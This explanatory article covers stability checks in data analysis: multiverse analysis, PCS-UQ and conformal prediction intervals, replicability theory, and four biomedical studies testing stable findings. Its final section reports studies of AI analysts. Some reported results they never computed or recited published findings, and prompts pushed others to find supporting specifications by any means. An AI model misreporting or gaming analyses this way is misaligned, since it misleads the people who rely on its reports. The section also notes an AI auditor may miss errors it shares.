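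Rohrer and colleagues warn against treating the share of specifications that show an effect as the probability that the effect is real. A share of 90% does not mean the effect is 90% likely to be real, because the specifications are not equally likely to be correct and many are nearly identical. An analyst could raise the share just by adding ten slight variations of a specification that shows the effect. Rohrer and colleagues still consider multiverse analysis valuable, mainly for reflecting on and criticising research, but they advise against taking it too seriously.

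Preregistration makes it harder to pick a favourable result, but it leaves other reasonable analysis plans untested. Rewolinski and Yu add that it can discourage unexpected discoveries. They prefer to let analysts explore freely and then require evidence that a finding is stable under different data-cleaning choices and other reasonable perturbations.

Stability checks protect less against selective reporting. The cancer team could run both scaling rules, see what happened to gene B, and write a notebook that mentions only the joint scaling. Even if every reason in the notebook were sound, a reader couldn't know about the other 200 fits. Short and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches by preregistering the multiverse. The cancer team could register its two scaling rules, three models, 30% threshold and stability metric before fitting anything. It could still explore the data afterwards,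 as long as it said which results came from the plan.

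## How are stability checks turned into intervals?

When a stability check targets a prediction, an analyst can report the spread of results as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome. Suppose a hospital predicts how many days each new patient will stay. If the forecast is 10 days, the person planning beds also needs to know whether 14 days would be a surprise. With 90% intervals, about 90% of patients' stays should fall within their intervals. The actual share of stays that do is called the coverage. An interval from 0 to 300 days would cover almost everyone, so a good method reaches the required coverage with narrow intervals.

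### What an ordinary interval leaves out

Analysts usually clean the data once, pick the model that predicts best, and calculate intervals that ignore the other options they had. In *Producing the Final Prediction Results*, a chapter of *Veridical Data Science*, Yu and Rebecca Barter instead predicted house prices in the city of Ames from 336 versions of the same data. The versions differed in seven cleaning choices, such as how to fill in missing categories, and they trained five kinds of model on each one.

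A random forest predicted best on the original version of the cleaned data, so an analyst who had cleaned the data only that way would have picked it. But none of the ten best combinations of model and cleaning used a random forest, and all ten predicted the square root or logarithm of the price, neither of which was used in the original version.

Yu and Barter kept the best 168 of the 1,680 combinations, refitted each to ten bootstrap samples, and built intervals from percentiles of the predictions. These intervals reflect uncertainty from sampling, data cleaning and model choice. But, as in any multiverse analysis, they also depend on which options the analyst lists. In her lecture slides, *Veridical Data Science Towards Trustworthy AI* (Yu, 2025), Yu uses "uncertainty quantification" only for stability checks whose perturbations follow a probability distribution. Bootstrap samples fit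 that description more naturally than a list of cleaning rules does.

### The steps of PCS-UQ

Yu's group has developed the idea into a method called PCS-UQ, where UQ stands for uncertainty quantification. For 90% intervals, the latest version works like this:

1. The analyst splits the data into a training part and a validation part, fits several kinds of model to the first, and keeps the *k* models that best predict the second.
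2. She puts the two parts back together, draws *B* bootstrap samples, and refits each surviving model to every sample.
3. For each record, she collects the predictions of the models whose samples happened to leave that record out. She finds the median of these predictions and their 5th and 95th percentiles.
4. She stretches all the intervals by one factor, γ, chosen so that they contain 90% of the known outcomes.

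Since each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the records, 1,000 samples give each record around 370 models that never saw it, and the analyst doesn't have to set aside separate data for calibration, which is the fourth step. The interval for a new patient is:

lower end = median − γ × (median − 5th percentile)

upper end = median + γ × (95th percentile − median)

Suppose the median prediction is 10 days, the percentiles are 8 and 13, and γ is 1.5. The lower end is 10 − 1.5 × 2 = 7 days and the upper end is 10 + 1.5 × 3 = 14.5 days. The interval extends further above the median because the models' predictions are more spread out on that side.

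To find γ, the analyst works out how much the interval would have needed to stretch to include each past patient's stay. A patient with the same three numbers who stayed 16 days was 6 days above the median, twice the distance from the median to the 95th percentile, and needed a γ of at least 2. One who stayed 9 days needed only 0.5. The analyst picks the smallest γ that is enough for 90% of the patients.

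The unstretched intervals are usually too narrow, because patients vary more than predictions do. Even if every model predicted 10 days for people with a broken hip, some patients would go home after 6 days and others after 15. A single γ corrects for this on average, but it can fail for particular kinds of patient. If the models agree closely about a group whose stays vary a lot, the group's intervals will be tiny, and stretching them by half will still leave them too narrow.

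Yu's group set *k* to 1 and *B* to 1,000 after trials on simulated data and five pilot datasets. Adding weaker models had made the intervals wider. But with only one kind of model, the intervals no longer show how much different kinds of model disagree. This version also leaves out data-cleaning choices, and the group tested it on datasets without missing values. It therefore perturbs only the sampling, one of the three sources of uncertainty in the textbook's intervals. Calibration can make up for the other two only if they cause errors on the known outcomes.

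### Conformal prediction

The main alternative is conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out its theory. In the simplest form, split conformal prediction, the analyst fits one model to part of the data and measures its errors on the rest. Suppose she has 99 held-out patients and wants 90% coverage. She takes the 90th smallest error, say 4 days, and gives every new patient an interval of the prediction plus or minus 4 days. With *n* held-out patients, she would take the error whose rank is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.

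A new patient brings the total to 100. If the patients are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds for any model, though a poor model leads to wide intervals. But it requires exchangeability, which fails if the hospital starts sending patients home earlier.

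The 90% is also an average over patients. If nine tenths of them are routine cases with 95% coverage and the rest are complex cases with 45% coverage, the total is still 90%:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that an exact guarantee for each individual is impossible without assumptions about the data. The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. With only 99 calibration patients, the true coverage for future patients would usually be between about 83% and 95%.

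Models that already produce a range of likely outcomes can still benefit from conformal calibration. Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. In a simulated example, a region had to contain about 96.8% of one model's predicted probability to cover 95% of the outcomes. When labelled records were limited, using more of them for calibration could improve coverage even though the predictions became less accurate.

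Neither conformal prediction nor PCS-UQ can calibrate intervals for patients the analyst removed from the data. If she drops everyone who was transferred to another hospital, her intervals' 90% coverage applies only to patients who stay until they go home.

Both methods also need outcomes that somebody eventually observes. The hospital learns how long each patient stayed, but it never observes the true effect of a nurse's phone call, so it can't count how many intervals contained that effect. An interval for a patient's probability of returning might be useful, but the hospital observes only whether the patient returns. *Veridical Data Science* says such intervals are hard to calibrate for this reason.

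### How the two compare

Yu's group compared PCS-UQ with three conformal methods on 17 datasets with numerical outcomes, such as house prices and concrete strength. The datasets had between 768 and 53,940 records. The group aimed for 90% coverage and averaged its results over ten random splits into training and test data.

Every method's coverage was between 89% and 92% on every dataset, so the comparison depends on width and on coverage within subgroups. The researchers formed the subgroups using the most important predictor in each dataset, for example by separating smokers from non-smokers when predicting insurance charges. PCS-UQ had no information about these subgroups.

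| Conformal method | How it works | How much narrower PCS-UQ's intervals were | Its coverage within subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Adds the same margin to every prediction | 10–20% | Too low in several |
| Studentized | Uses a second model to predict the size of the errors | 10–20% | Mostly near the target |
| Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | Combines models fitted to bootstrap samples | 5% | Too low in some |

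PCS-UQ's coverage stayed on target on average across subgroups, but it fell slightly short for power plants on hot days, where the conformal methods' coverage did not. Multiplying seems to matter for subgroup coverage, because when the group instead added a constant to PCS-UQ's intervals for Miami house prices, coverage became too low for houses above 2,850 square feet.

Getting both narrow intervals and good subgroup coverage can be difficult. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that methods with more even coverage often produced larger prediction sets, and that some methods with small sets had less even coverage.

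The advantage in width is harder to interpret. For each conformal method, Yu's group used the kind of model that gave the narrowest intervals on the test data, averaged over all 17 datasets. An analyst would not have that information in practice, so this choice favoured the conformal methods. But it also meant that two of the three conformal methods had to use XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on every dataset, while PCS-UQ could choose a different kind of model for each one.

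The split and Studentized methods also reserved half their training data for calibration. When the group trained them on 75% of it instead, PCS-UQ's lead shrank but didn't disappear. The jackknife method, which reserves no data, came within 5% of PCS-UQ. In September 2025, Yu had reported a lead of about 20% over the best conformal methods, but that comparison didn't include the jackknife. Much of that lead therefore probably came from using the data better.

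When the outcome is a category, PCS-UQ produces a set of labels instead of an interval. On six datasets, its sets were typically 23% to 34% smaller than those of the conformal methods, depending on the method compared. Its sets were the smallest on five of the six.

The group also ran three tests with photographs. On one collection with 100 categories, the average set contained 3.7 labels, compared with 6.5 for the best conformal method. On the other two, the sets were about 35% and 21% smaller. However, refitting a neural network to many bootstrap samples took 350 minutes on the first collection, instead of 2. A shortcut that trains one network and adds random noise to its weights took 3 minutes and gave sets averaging 4.2 labels, which seems a good trade-off.

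### What the group has proved

Yu's group has proved that a modified version of PCS-UQ reaches at least the target coverage on average when the data points are exchangeable. This version uses separate data for choosing the model, fitting it and calculating γ. Because the calibration patients were not used in the earlier steps, the amount each patient's interval must be stretched can serve as the error in the conformal argument about ranks.

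The proof doesn't cover the version in the main experiments, which reuses records. A model that did well in the prediction check partly by luck will look slightly too accurate on the records used for that check, so γ may come out too small. The test results suggest this effect was minor. The theorem also doesn't guarantee coverage within subgroups, so the only evidence for that is experimental.

The proof also shows that the guarantee comes from calibration. An analyst could skip the prediction check, bootstrap a terrible model, and still get 90% coverage by stretching the intervals enough. The stability steps affect how wide the intervals are and which patients they cover. The experiments split each dataset randomly, which made exchangeability true by design, so they don't show how well the hospital's intervals will work next year or in another city.

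### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

A follow-up method deals with the problem of models that agree about patients who vary. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, a paper Yu co-wrote, estimate separately how much outcomes vary and how much the models disagree. They call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and give each its own factor:

interval = prediction ± (γ₁ × variation in outcomes + γ₂ × disagreement between models)

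In simulations, PCS intervals covered slightly too few outcomes where data were plentiful and were too wide where data were scarce. Intervals based only on the variation in outcomes covered too few where data were scarce. CLEAR's coverage stayed close to the target in both cases.

On 17 real datasets, with a coverage target of 95%, PCS intervals were on average 17.5% wider than CLEAR's. Intervals that used only the variation in outcomes around the PCS prediction were 3% wider than CLEAR's. Accounting for disagreement between models therefore narrowed the average interval only slightly, though the simulations suggest it matters for unusual cases.

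Azizi and colleagues left cleaning choices out of that comparison and included them only in a case study of the Ames houses. With all 80 predictors and a target coverage of 90%, CLEAR intervals averaged $55,910 wide and covered 88% of prices, while PCS intervals averaged $57,594 and covered 89%. With only two predictors, the average widths were $95,177 for CLEAR and $107,880 for PCS. These figures don't show how much of the width came from the cleaning choices, which an analyst would need to know to decide whether including them is worth the effort.

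### Guarantees about stability itself

Bagging is one way to make an algorithm stable by construction. It fits a model to many random samples of the data and averages the predictions, as random forests do. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2023) measures stability by how much a prediction changes when one training record is removed. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-stable if, for any dataset and any new case, removing a single record changes the prediction by more than ε for at most a share δ of the records.

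They prove that bagging achieves this for any model whose predictions lie between 0 and 1, provided that

δ × ε² ≥ 1 / (4(*n* − 1)) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here *n* is the number of records and *p* is the chance that a given record appears in a sample. Suppose a hospital predicts the risk of readmission from 2,000 patients and each sample contains half of them, so that *p* / (1 − *p*) is 1. If ε is 0.05, δ is about 0.05, so there are at most about 100 patients for whom removing that patient alone would change a new patient's predicted risk by more than five percentage points. This guarantee holds when predictions are averaged over all possible samples, and it is somewhat weaker for a finite number of samples.

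The theorem needs no assumptions about the data, and Soloff and colleagues show that nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor without knowing more about the model. But it doesn't guarantee stability when the single most influential record is removed. For example, a model might predict a risk of 100% for anyone in its training data and 0% for everyone else. After bagging with half-sized samples, it gives each training patient a risk of 50%, which falls to zero if that patient's record is removed.

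The result also covers only the removal of one record at a time, whereas removing 35 chosen patients reversed the phone-call finding. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the bagging result to the removal of several records. It also shows that prediction intervals from stable algorithms can have coverage guarantees for the particular training data used.

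Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, set a much stricter requirement. Two people draw separate samples, S₁ and S₂, from the same population and run the same algorithm, A, with the same random seed, *r*. They must get exactly the same output with a probability of at least 1 − ρ:

Pr[A(S₁; *r*) = A(S₂; *r*)] ≥ 1 − ρ

The authors first called this property "reproducibility" but switched to "replicability" in later work, after learning that their usage conflicted with the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions.

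Two samples almost never give the same average, but random rounding can make the reported results agree exactly. Suppose two teams estimate a readmission rate as 11.8% and 12.1%. They use their shared seed to place a grid of cells, each three points wide, at a random position, and each team reports the midpoint of the cell containing its estimate. The reported values differ only if a cell boundary falls in the 0.3-point gap between the estimates, which has a 10% chance of happening. Rounding can move each estimate by up to 1.5 points.

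To keep the answer accurate as well, the teams need more data. For basic estimates like this one, Impagliazzo and colleagues show that the number of records needed grows in proportion to 1/ρ², so halving ρ, the chance of disagreement, takes about four times as many.

*On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) cites learning tasks for which no algorithm can meet the requirement without a shared seed. *Replicability and stability in learning* (2023) studies what is possible when the teams can't share a seed, for example because nobody recorded it. Algorithms can then still have a weaker property called global stability, but an algorithm can have this property and give the same output only 1% of the time.

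Even with a shared seed, the guarantee applies only if both teams sample the same population and make the same choices. It does not apply if one team counts patients with no follow-up record as healthy and the other drops them, because the teams are then running different algorithms.

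## Do findings that pass stability checks turn out to be true?

Some findings that passed stability checks have held up against new evidence, but such tests are rare, and most come from Bin Yu's group. Yu co-authored all four studies below, in which researchers compared stability-checked findings with evidence from outside the original dataset. Rewolinski and Yu list two of the four among the successes of PCS, which they say are mostly biomedical because the group works closely with medical experts. Researchers are also more likely to publish projects that worked, so four published studies can't show how often the approach succeeds.

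### Gene interactions in fruit flies

Proteins called transcription factors help switch genes on by attaching to stretches of DNA called enhancers. In *iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions*, Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017) looked for combinations of these proteins that work together in fruit-fly embryos. They had 7,809 DNA sequences, some of them active enhancers, and held out half for testing.

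Their method fits a random forest, identifies the proteins most useful for prediction, and fits another forest that considers those proteins more often. After several rounds, it looks for combinations of proteins that often appear together along the branches of the trees. The researchers repeat the last round on bootstrap samples, and a combination's stability score is the share of samples in which it appears.

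Twenty pairs of proteins scored above 0.5. Other scientists had already reported that 80% of these pairs interact physically, including three pairs among the proteins Giant, Krüppel and Hunchback, which are some of the best understood in the embryo.

This is encouraging, but interpreting the 80% requires knowing what share of the low-scoring pairs had also been reported. Biologists have studied these proteins for decades, so that share may be high too. The stability score would add little if it were 70%, but would be very informative if it were only 10%. The four stable pairs that haven't been reported could be false, or nobody may have looked for them yet.

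Basu and colleagues also found combinations of three proteins. Fewer than 10% of the held-out sequences were active when levels of Krüppel were low, compared with up to 60% when Krüppel, Giant and a third protein, Zelda, were all plentiful. They had little earlier research to compare such combinations with, so they present them as candidates for experiments.

The three-protein results also depended on the method. An ordinary random forest found no three-protein combination with a score above 0.5, while the fifth round of the new method found nine. Both predicted equally well, so the researchers couldn't have used prediction accuracy to decide which list to believe. They prefer the later rounds because these did better in simulations where they had written the rules and knew which combinations were real.

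### Heart muscle in the laboratory

The strongest experimental test concerns hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) used heart scans and genetic data from 29,661 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, to look for cases where the effect of one gene depends on another (epistasis).

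The researchers narrowed about 15 million genetic variants to 1,405 and trained a model to distinguish people with high heart weight from people with low heart weight. It was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That was the best of the methods they tried, but it is a weak result for a framework in which analysts should interpret only models that predict well. Three interactions between regions of DNA, all involving the region around the gene CCDC141, were stable, including when the researchers changed the cutoffs for high and low heart weight.

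Wang and colleagues then tested two of the three interactions by silencing genes in heart muscle cells. They had grown the cells from stem cells, some from a patient with an inherited form of the disease and some from a person without it. For CCDC141 and a gene called IGF1R, the median cell shrank by these amounts:

| Genes silenced | Healthy cells | Diseased cells |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC141 | no effect | 3.2% |
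| IGF1R | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| Both | 9.3% | 8.5% |

In healthy cells, silencing both genes had a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects, as expected if the genes interact. In diseased cells, the effect of silencing both was 8.5%, exactly the sum of the separate effects (3.2% and 5.3%). Wang and colleagues report that their statistical tests ruled out simple addition in both kinds of cell, but the medians show an interaction only in the healthy ones. The second pair, CCDC141 and TTN, also passed their tests, but silencing both shrank diseased cells by 3.3%, hardly more than silencing CCDC141 alone.

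The experiment shows that these genes affect the size of heart cells, which the scans and genetic data couldn't establish. It is less direct evidence about the original finding, because silencing a gene is a much more drastic change than carrying a common variant near it. Wang and colleagues also didn't silence any pairs that had failed the stability check, so nobody knows how many of those would have passed the same tests. They couldn't repeat the genetic analysis on other people, because no other large database combined heart scans with genetic data.

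A separate group in Germany and Britain has produced some indirect support. In *Discovery and characterization of gene-by-environment and epistatic genetic effects*, Welz, Pierotti and colleagues (2026) edited the fish version of CCDC141 in four strains of medaka, a small Japanese fish. The embryos' heart rate rose in two strains and didn't change significantly in the other two, so the gene's effect seems to depend on the fish's other genes. But they measured heart rate, not muscle size, and they point out that the experiment doesn't confirm an interaction between any specific pair of genes.

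### Patients who took Vioxx

The third study, *Stable discovery of interpretable subgroups via calibration in causal studies* (Dwivedi, Tan and colleagues, 2020), reanalysed the VIGOR trial to find groups of patients who were especially likely to benefit from the painkiller Vioxx or be harmed by it. In the trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen. On average, Vioxx caused fewer stomach and bowel problems but more heart attacks and other events involving blood clots.

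Nobody can observe how the same patient would have done on the other drug, so an ordinary prediction check doesn't work here. Dwivedi and colleagues sorted patients by the effect a model predicted for them, then compared those on Vioxx with those on naproxen within each group. All 18 methods they tried did poorly on this test when judged across the whole range of patients. But the patients with the largest predicted effects tended to show larger effects in data not used to fit the models.

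The team then made seven perturbations, such as splitting the data differently and changing the definition of "elderly". It kept only the methods that ranked in the top ten every time, averaged them, and searched for simple descriptions of the patients they identified. Across 60 runs, the full set of descriptions wasn't stable, but certain groups kept reappearing, so the team scored each group separately and kept the three most stable for each outcome.

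Yu and Kumbier warn that changing the target after finding it unstable is risky. The team guarded against this by setting aside 20% of the patients and using them only once, at the end. It also checked the groups in a second trial, APPROVe, with 2,587 patients, and describes the results as "further supporting evidence".

That wording seems about right. APPROVe compared Vioxx with a placebo, so it couldn't directly test who has fewer stomach problems on Vioxx than on naproxen. It was also about a third the size of VIGOR, and clot-related events are rare, so estimates for small groups are very uncertain. The groups are medically plausible. They include people with earlier stomach or bowel problems, for whom choosing Vioxx over naproxen reduced stomach problems the most, and elderly men, for whom Vioxx added a larger risk of clots. A doctor might have guessed both, so the study is better evidence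 that the method can recover sensible groups than that it can discover surprising ones.

### Injured children at other hospitals

The fourth study did compare stable findings with less stable ones. A network of American emergency departments had developed a rule for deciding which children can safely avoid an abdominal CT scan after a blow to the torso. If a child has none of seven warning signs, the risk of an injury that needs urgent treatment is very low. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* (Kornblith, Singh and colleagues, 2022) used the records behind that rule to build alternative rules with several other algorithms. Three of the seven signs kept recurring: a wound or seat-belt mark on the abdomen, abdominal tenderness, and reduced consciousness.

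They then tested the signs on 2,188 children from a separate study.

| | Original data (12,044 children) | Outside data (2,188 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries needing urgent treatment | 203 | 62 |
| Caught by all seven signs | 197 | 60 |
| Caught by the three stable signs | 186 | 60 |

The four less stable signs added nothing in the outside data, probably not just because of luck. In the original data, they caught 11 of the 203 injuries, or 5.4%. At that rate, they should have caught about three of the 62 injuries in the outside data, and the chance of catching none would be about 3% (0.946⁶²). The developers had chosen the seven signs to suit the original data, which may have made these four look more useful than they are.

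Kornblith and colleagues also report that the rules ranked in the same order on the outside data as on the original data. One rule, built with iterative random forests, caught 98% of injuries in the data used to build it but only 71% in held-out data from the same hospitals. This drop supports prediction checks more than stability checks, since an ordinary held-out test was enough to reveal it. The original rule, which its developers built without PCS, performed as well as any of the others.

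Other researchers have tested that original rule or planned to. *Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children* describes a plan to test it at six hospitals in California and Texas. In *Validation of PECARN as a clinical decision rule for CT imaging*, Tsang, Fung and colleagues (2026) applied it to past patients at a trauma centre in Hong Kong. Both studies concern the rule's seven signs together, so they don't address whether three would be enough.

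### Do robust findings replicate more often?

SCORE provides a broader and more independent test because it measured reproducibility, robustness and replicability across the social and behavioural sciences. If stability is a sign of truth, findings that hold up under reanalysis should also replicate more often in new data than findings that don't.

Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, compared the three measures and found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Suppose half of all claims pass each of two checks. The correlations would then mean the following:

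| Correlation | Claims that passed the first check: share passing the second | Claims that failed the first check: share passing the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 65% | 35% |
| −0.04 | 48% | 52% |
| −0.23 | 38% | 62% |

A correlation of 0.30 would therefore help someone decide which of many claims to believe, though they would still make many mistakes. The other two correlations would not help, and might mislead them. Comparisons between fields showed a similar pattern. Education had the highest estimated replication rate (63%) and the lowest reproducibility rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproducibility rate (70%). The margins of error were wide, so these rankings could easily change.

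There are several reasons not to conclude that stability is worthless. SCORE mostly tested robustness on papers whose results had already reproduced, and Abatayo and colleagues say this probably distorted the correlation between those two measures. The measures are also noisy. Five reanalyses give only a rough idea of how robust a claim is, and a single replication can fail by chance. Noise like this makes correlations look weaker:

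observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second)

If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. But this kind of noise shrinks a correlation towards zero, so it can't by itself explain why two of the three correlations were slightly negative.

SCORE also didn't test PCS itself, since its reanalysts had no common prediction check. But Yu's argument that an unstable result is less likely to hold up in new data applies to any analysis. SCORE is the largest test of that idea so far and gives it little support, at least for published claims that were all originally statistically significant.

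Human forecasters did somewhat better. According to the Center for Open Science, two methods of collecting their forecasts had success rates of 76% and 78% in predicting whether claims would replicate, by the best measure for each. The forecasters could consider whether a claim was plausible, which reanalysing the same data cannot show.

### How a stable finding can be false

Stability checks can't detect a mistake that every specification shares. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether walking helps patients recover. It gives step counters to 10,000 patients when they go home and scores their recovery a month later. Walking actually makes no difference, but patients who were healthier to begin with walk more and recover better. The hospital has no measure of this initial health, which makes it an unmeasured confounder, a hidden cause of both the walking and the recovery.

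Suppose initial health has a correlation of 0.6 with walking and 0.5 with recovery, and nothing else connects the two. With everything measured in standard deviations, the analyst will find:

apparent effect of walking = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

The analyst does a careful stability check, with three ways of cleaning the step counts, four sets of other variables to adjust for, and three models. The hospital's records contain little information about initial health, so none of these choices changes the estimate much. All 36 estimates fall between 0.27 and 0.33. Bootstrap samples give about the same range, because the standard error is only about 0.01. The true effect is zero, so all the estimates are wrong by about 0.30, and a larger study would make them more precise without reducing this error.

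Measuring initial health would solve the problem. The standard formula for adjusting one correlation for another variable gives:

adjusted effect = (0.30 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0

A prediction check wouldn't reveal the mistake. In held-out patients, step counts would account for about 9% of the variation in recovery (0.30²), so a model that includes them would beat the same model without them. The prediction would be sound, since a patient who walks a lot probably will recover well. The hospital would discover its mistake only by acting on the finding. If it persuaded a random half of its patients to walk more, they would recover no better than the others, because both groups would have started out equally healthy.

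Other hospitals could replicate this finding and it would still be false, as in the example of nurses who mostly reached healthier patients.

The analyst can at least calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to produce the whole effect. In this simple case, its correlations with walking and recovery would have to multiply to 0.30. Two correlations of 0.55 would be enough, which is quite believable for something as important as a patient's health. If both correlations had to be 0.95, a hidden factor would be a much less likely explanation.

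This problem affects some of the four PCS studies much more than others. In the Vioxx trial, patients were assigned to drugs at random, so their health can't explain the average difference between the drugs. The rule for injured children only has to predict, so it doesn't matter whether a seat-belt mark causes an injury or merely accompanies one. But the fruit-fly and heart studies began with patterns in observational data, where a high stability score is only weak evidence of cause and effect. The gene-silencing experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the scores that led to it.

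### How a true finding can be unstable

The opposite error is to discard an effect that is real but weak. Suppose one standard deviation more sleep improves patients' recovery by 0.05 standard deviations. The hospital has sleep records for 625 patients, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 (1/√625). Even if the hospital's estimate is exactly 0.05, about 11% of bootstrap samples will make sleep look harmful. An analyst who requires 95% of the results to point the same way will drop sleep from the list, even though walking, which has no effect on recovery, would easily pass the same test with the same 625 patients.

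More data would fix this error, unlike the previous one. With 10,000 patients, the standard error would be about 0.01, and almost every bootstrap sample would show that sleep helps.

In genetics, the amount of data needed can be enormous. Welz and colleagues simulated human studies using effects like those they had measured in fish, including dominance, in which two copies of a variant don't have twice the effect of one. For a variant with a frequency of 1% at a typical location in the DNA, they couldn't detect dominance even with ten million people. Wang and colleagues had fewer than 30,000 and found no stable interactions among three or more regions. They attribute this to the weakness of the signal, and such interactions may well exist.

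The study of injured children shows how this error could harm patients. A doctor who used only the three stable signs would have missed 11 children in the original data whom the full rule caught. Kornblith and colleagues call the resulting sensitivity "unacceptably low", even though the three signs did just as well on the outside data. Because a missed injury can kill, while an unnecessary scan slightly raises a child's risk of cancer, it makes sense to keep a sign even if its value is uncertain.

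### A minimum requirement

Yu and Kumbier describe the PCS principles as "minimum requirements" and stability as "a prerequisite for knowledge". They don't claim that stability proves a finding true. On this view, the hospital should reject a claim about walking if it changes with every cleaning rule, but stability alone isn't enough reason to accept the claim.

This is a good answer to the problem of hidden confounders. It also works for weak effects, as long as analysts are careful about what they report when a check fails. Sleep does help, but the data from the 625 patients don't establish that, so the hospital doesn't yet know it. The analyst would be wrong only to report that sleep has no effect.

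Yu and Kumbier also propose using PCS as a recommendation system for scientific hypotheses. Fifteen million genetic variants form more than 100 trillion pairs, and a laboratory can test only a handful. To be useful, the recommendations only have to be true more often than those from other methods. Suppose a laboratory can run 20 experiments and 10% of the plausible candidates are real. Testing candidates at random would lead to about two discoveries. If 40% of the stable candidates were real, testing those would lead to about eight, although most of the recommendations would still be wrong.

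Nobody has measured these percentages for PCS. Researchers would have to test some candidates that failed the stability check and some that a simpler method ranked highly. Only Kornblith and colleagues came close to doing this, with seven warning signs and 62 injuries. A laboratory that is already silencing genes could test how well the stability check selects candidates fairly inexpensively, by adding a few rejected pairs to its next experiment.

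## Can the conclusions of AI analysts be trusted?

An AI analyst is an AI agent that analyses data and writes up a conclusion by itself. A hospital manager could give one the records of the nurses' phone calls and get a polished report in about an hour. SCORE's organisers thought they could recruit 500 analysts at most, but the manager could run an AI analyst hundreds of times. A single report means little if the runs disagree, and even if they agree, the manager still has to find out whether the agreement comes from the data or from habits and mistakes that the runs share.

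### Do AI analysts agree?

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested AI analysts on three datasets: the data on football referees and players' skin colour, a trial in which programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without, and surveys of American voters. For each dataset, the analysts had to test one hypothesis and estimate one precisely defined quantity, such as the difference in the probability of a red card between players with dark and light skin. This removes much of the problem that critics found in the human study of the referee data, where teams had interpreted the question in different ways.

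Each analyst used one of four language models and one of five personas, which are instructions about how to approach the work. One persona was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. The other two instructed the analyst to search for the specification that most favoured the hypothesis. The more extreme of the two included the words "I DONT CARE HOW".

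A separate AI auditor then read the transcript of every run, including the code. In early trials, some analysts had reported results they never computed, and others had recalled the published findings about referees without analysing the data. The auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs, or 67%.

Runs that passed the audit still disagreed. In the voter data, estimates of whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the most extreme persona than with the sceptical one in the voter data, and 66 points higher in the programming trial. Telling the analyst that the hypothesis was true made only a modest difference, but telling it to look for supporting evidence made a large one. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs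 with that instruction, compared with just over a fifth of the others, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The auditor is a weak point in this design. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models it was checking, and rejected 18% of that model's runs, compared with 48% of Qwen3 Coder's. Sonnet may have done better work, but an auditor may also overlook mistakes it would make itself. Bertran and colleagues say the best way to evaluate such auditors is still an open question.

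Managers are more likely to run an AI analyst several times and keep the report they like than to tell it to support a hypothesis no matter what. Suppose the phone calls make no difference, and each run has a 20% chance of wrongly reporting a benefit. Someone who runs the analyst ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one favourable report (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and it will come with working code that anyone can rerun. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their data and code, and to report the results of many runs. Published prompts would expose a biased instruction, but not how many reports someone had thrown away.

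More exact instructions help. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one human team from the referee study and let them depart from it where they had reason to. The estimates clustered around that team's result.

### When one choice decides the answer

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a pilot study modelled on the one with 164 finance teams, using 150 agents running on Anthropic's Claude models. Each agent worked alone with every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the American stock market, about seven billion records, and estimated how much six properties of the market had changed per year. The pilot, including two rounds of revision, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study took roughly 27 person-years.

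| Property of the market | Width of the middle half of the estimates (% per year) | Most important choice | Share of the variation it explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.7 | Count dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buyers' and sellers' prices) | 0.4 | Fit the trend to the spread or to its logarithm | 88% |
| Price impact of trades | 10.3 | Type of measure | 62% |
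| Volatility | 0.5 | Fit the trend to the volatility or to its logarithm | 21% |
| Market efficiency | 2.4 | Keep or ignore plus and minus signs | 17% |
| Realised spread (what dealers keep of the spread once the price has moved) | 5.3 | How to weight the trades | 14% |

The 95% is the extreme case. For three of the six properties, the most important choice explained less than a quarter of the variation.

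Agents that counted dollars found that trading volume had grown by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had shrunk by 4.6%. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so someone who read only one report would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Both groups can be right, because people can trade fewer shares for more money if share prices rise. A question that specified whether to count dollars or shares would have removed this disagreement.

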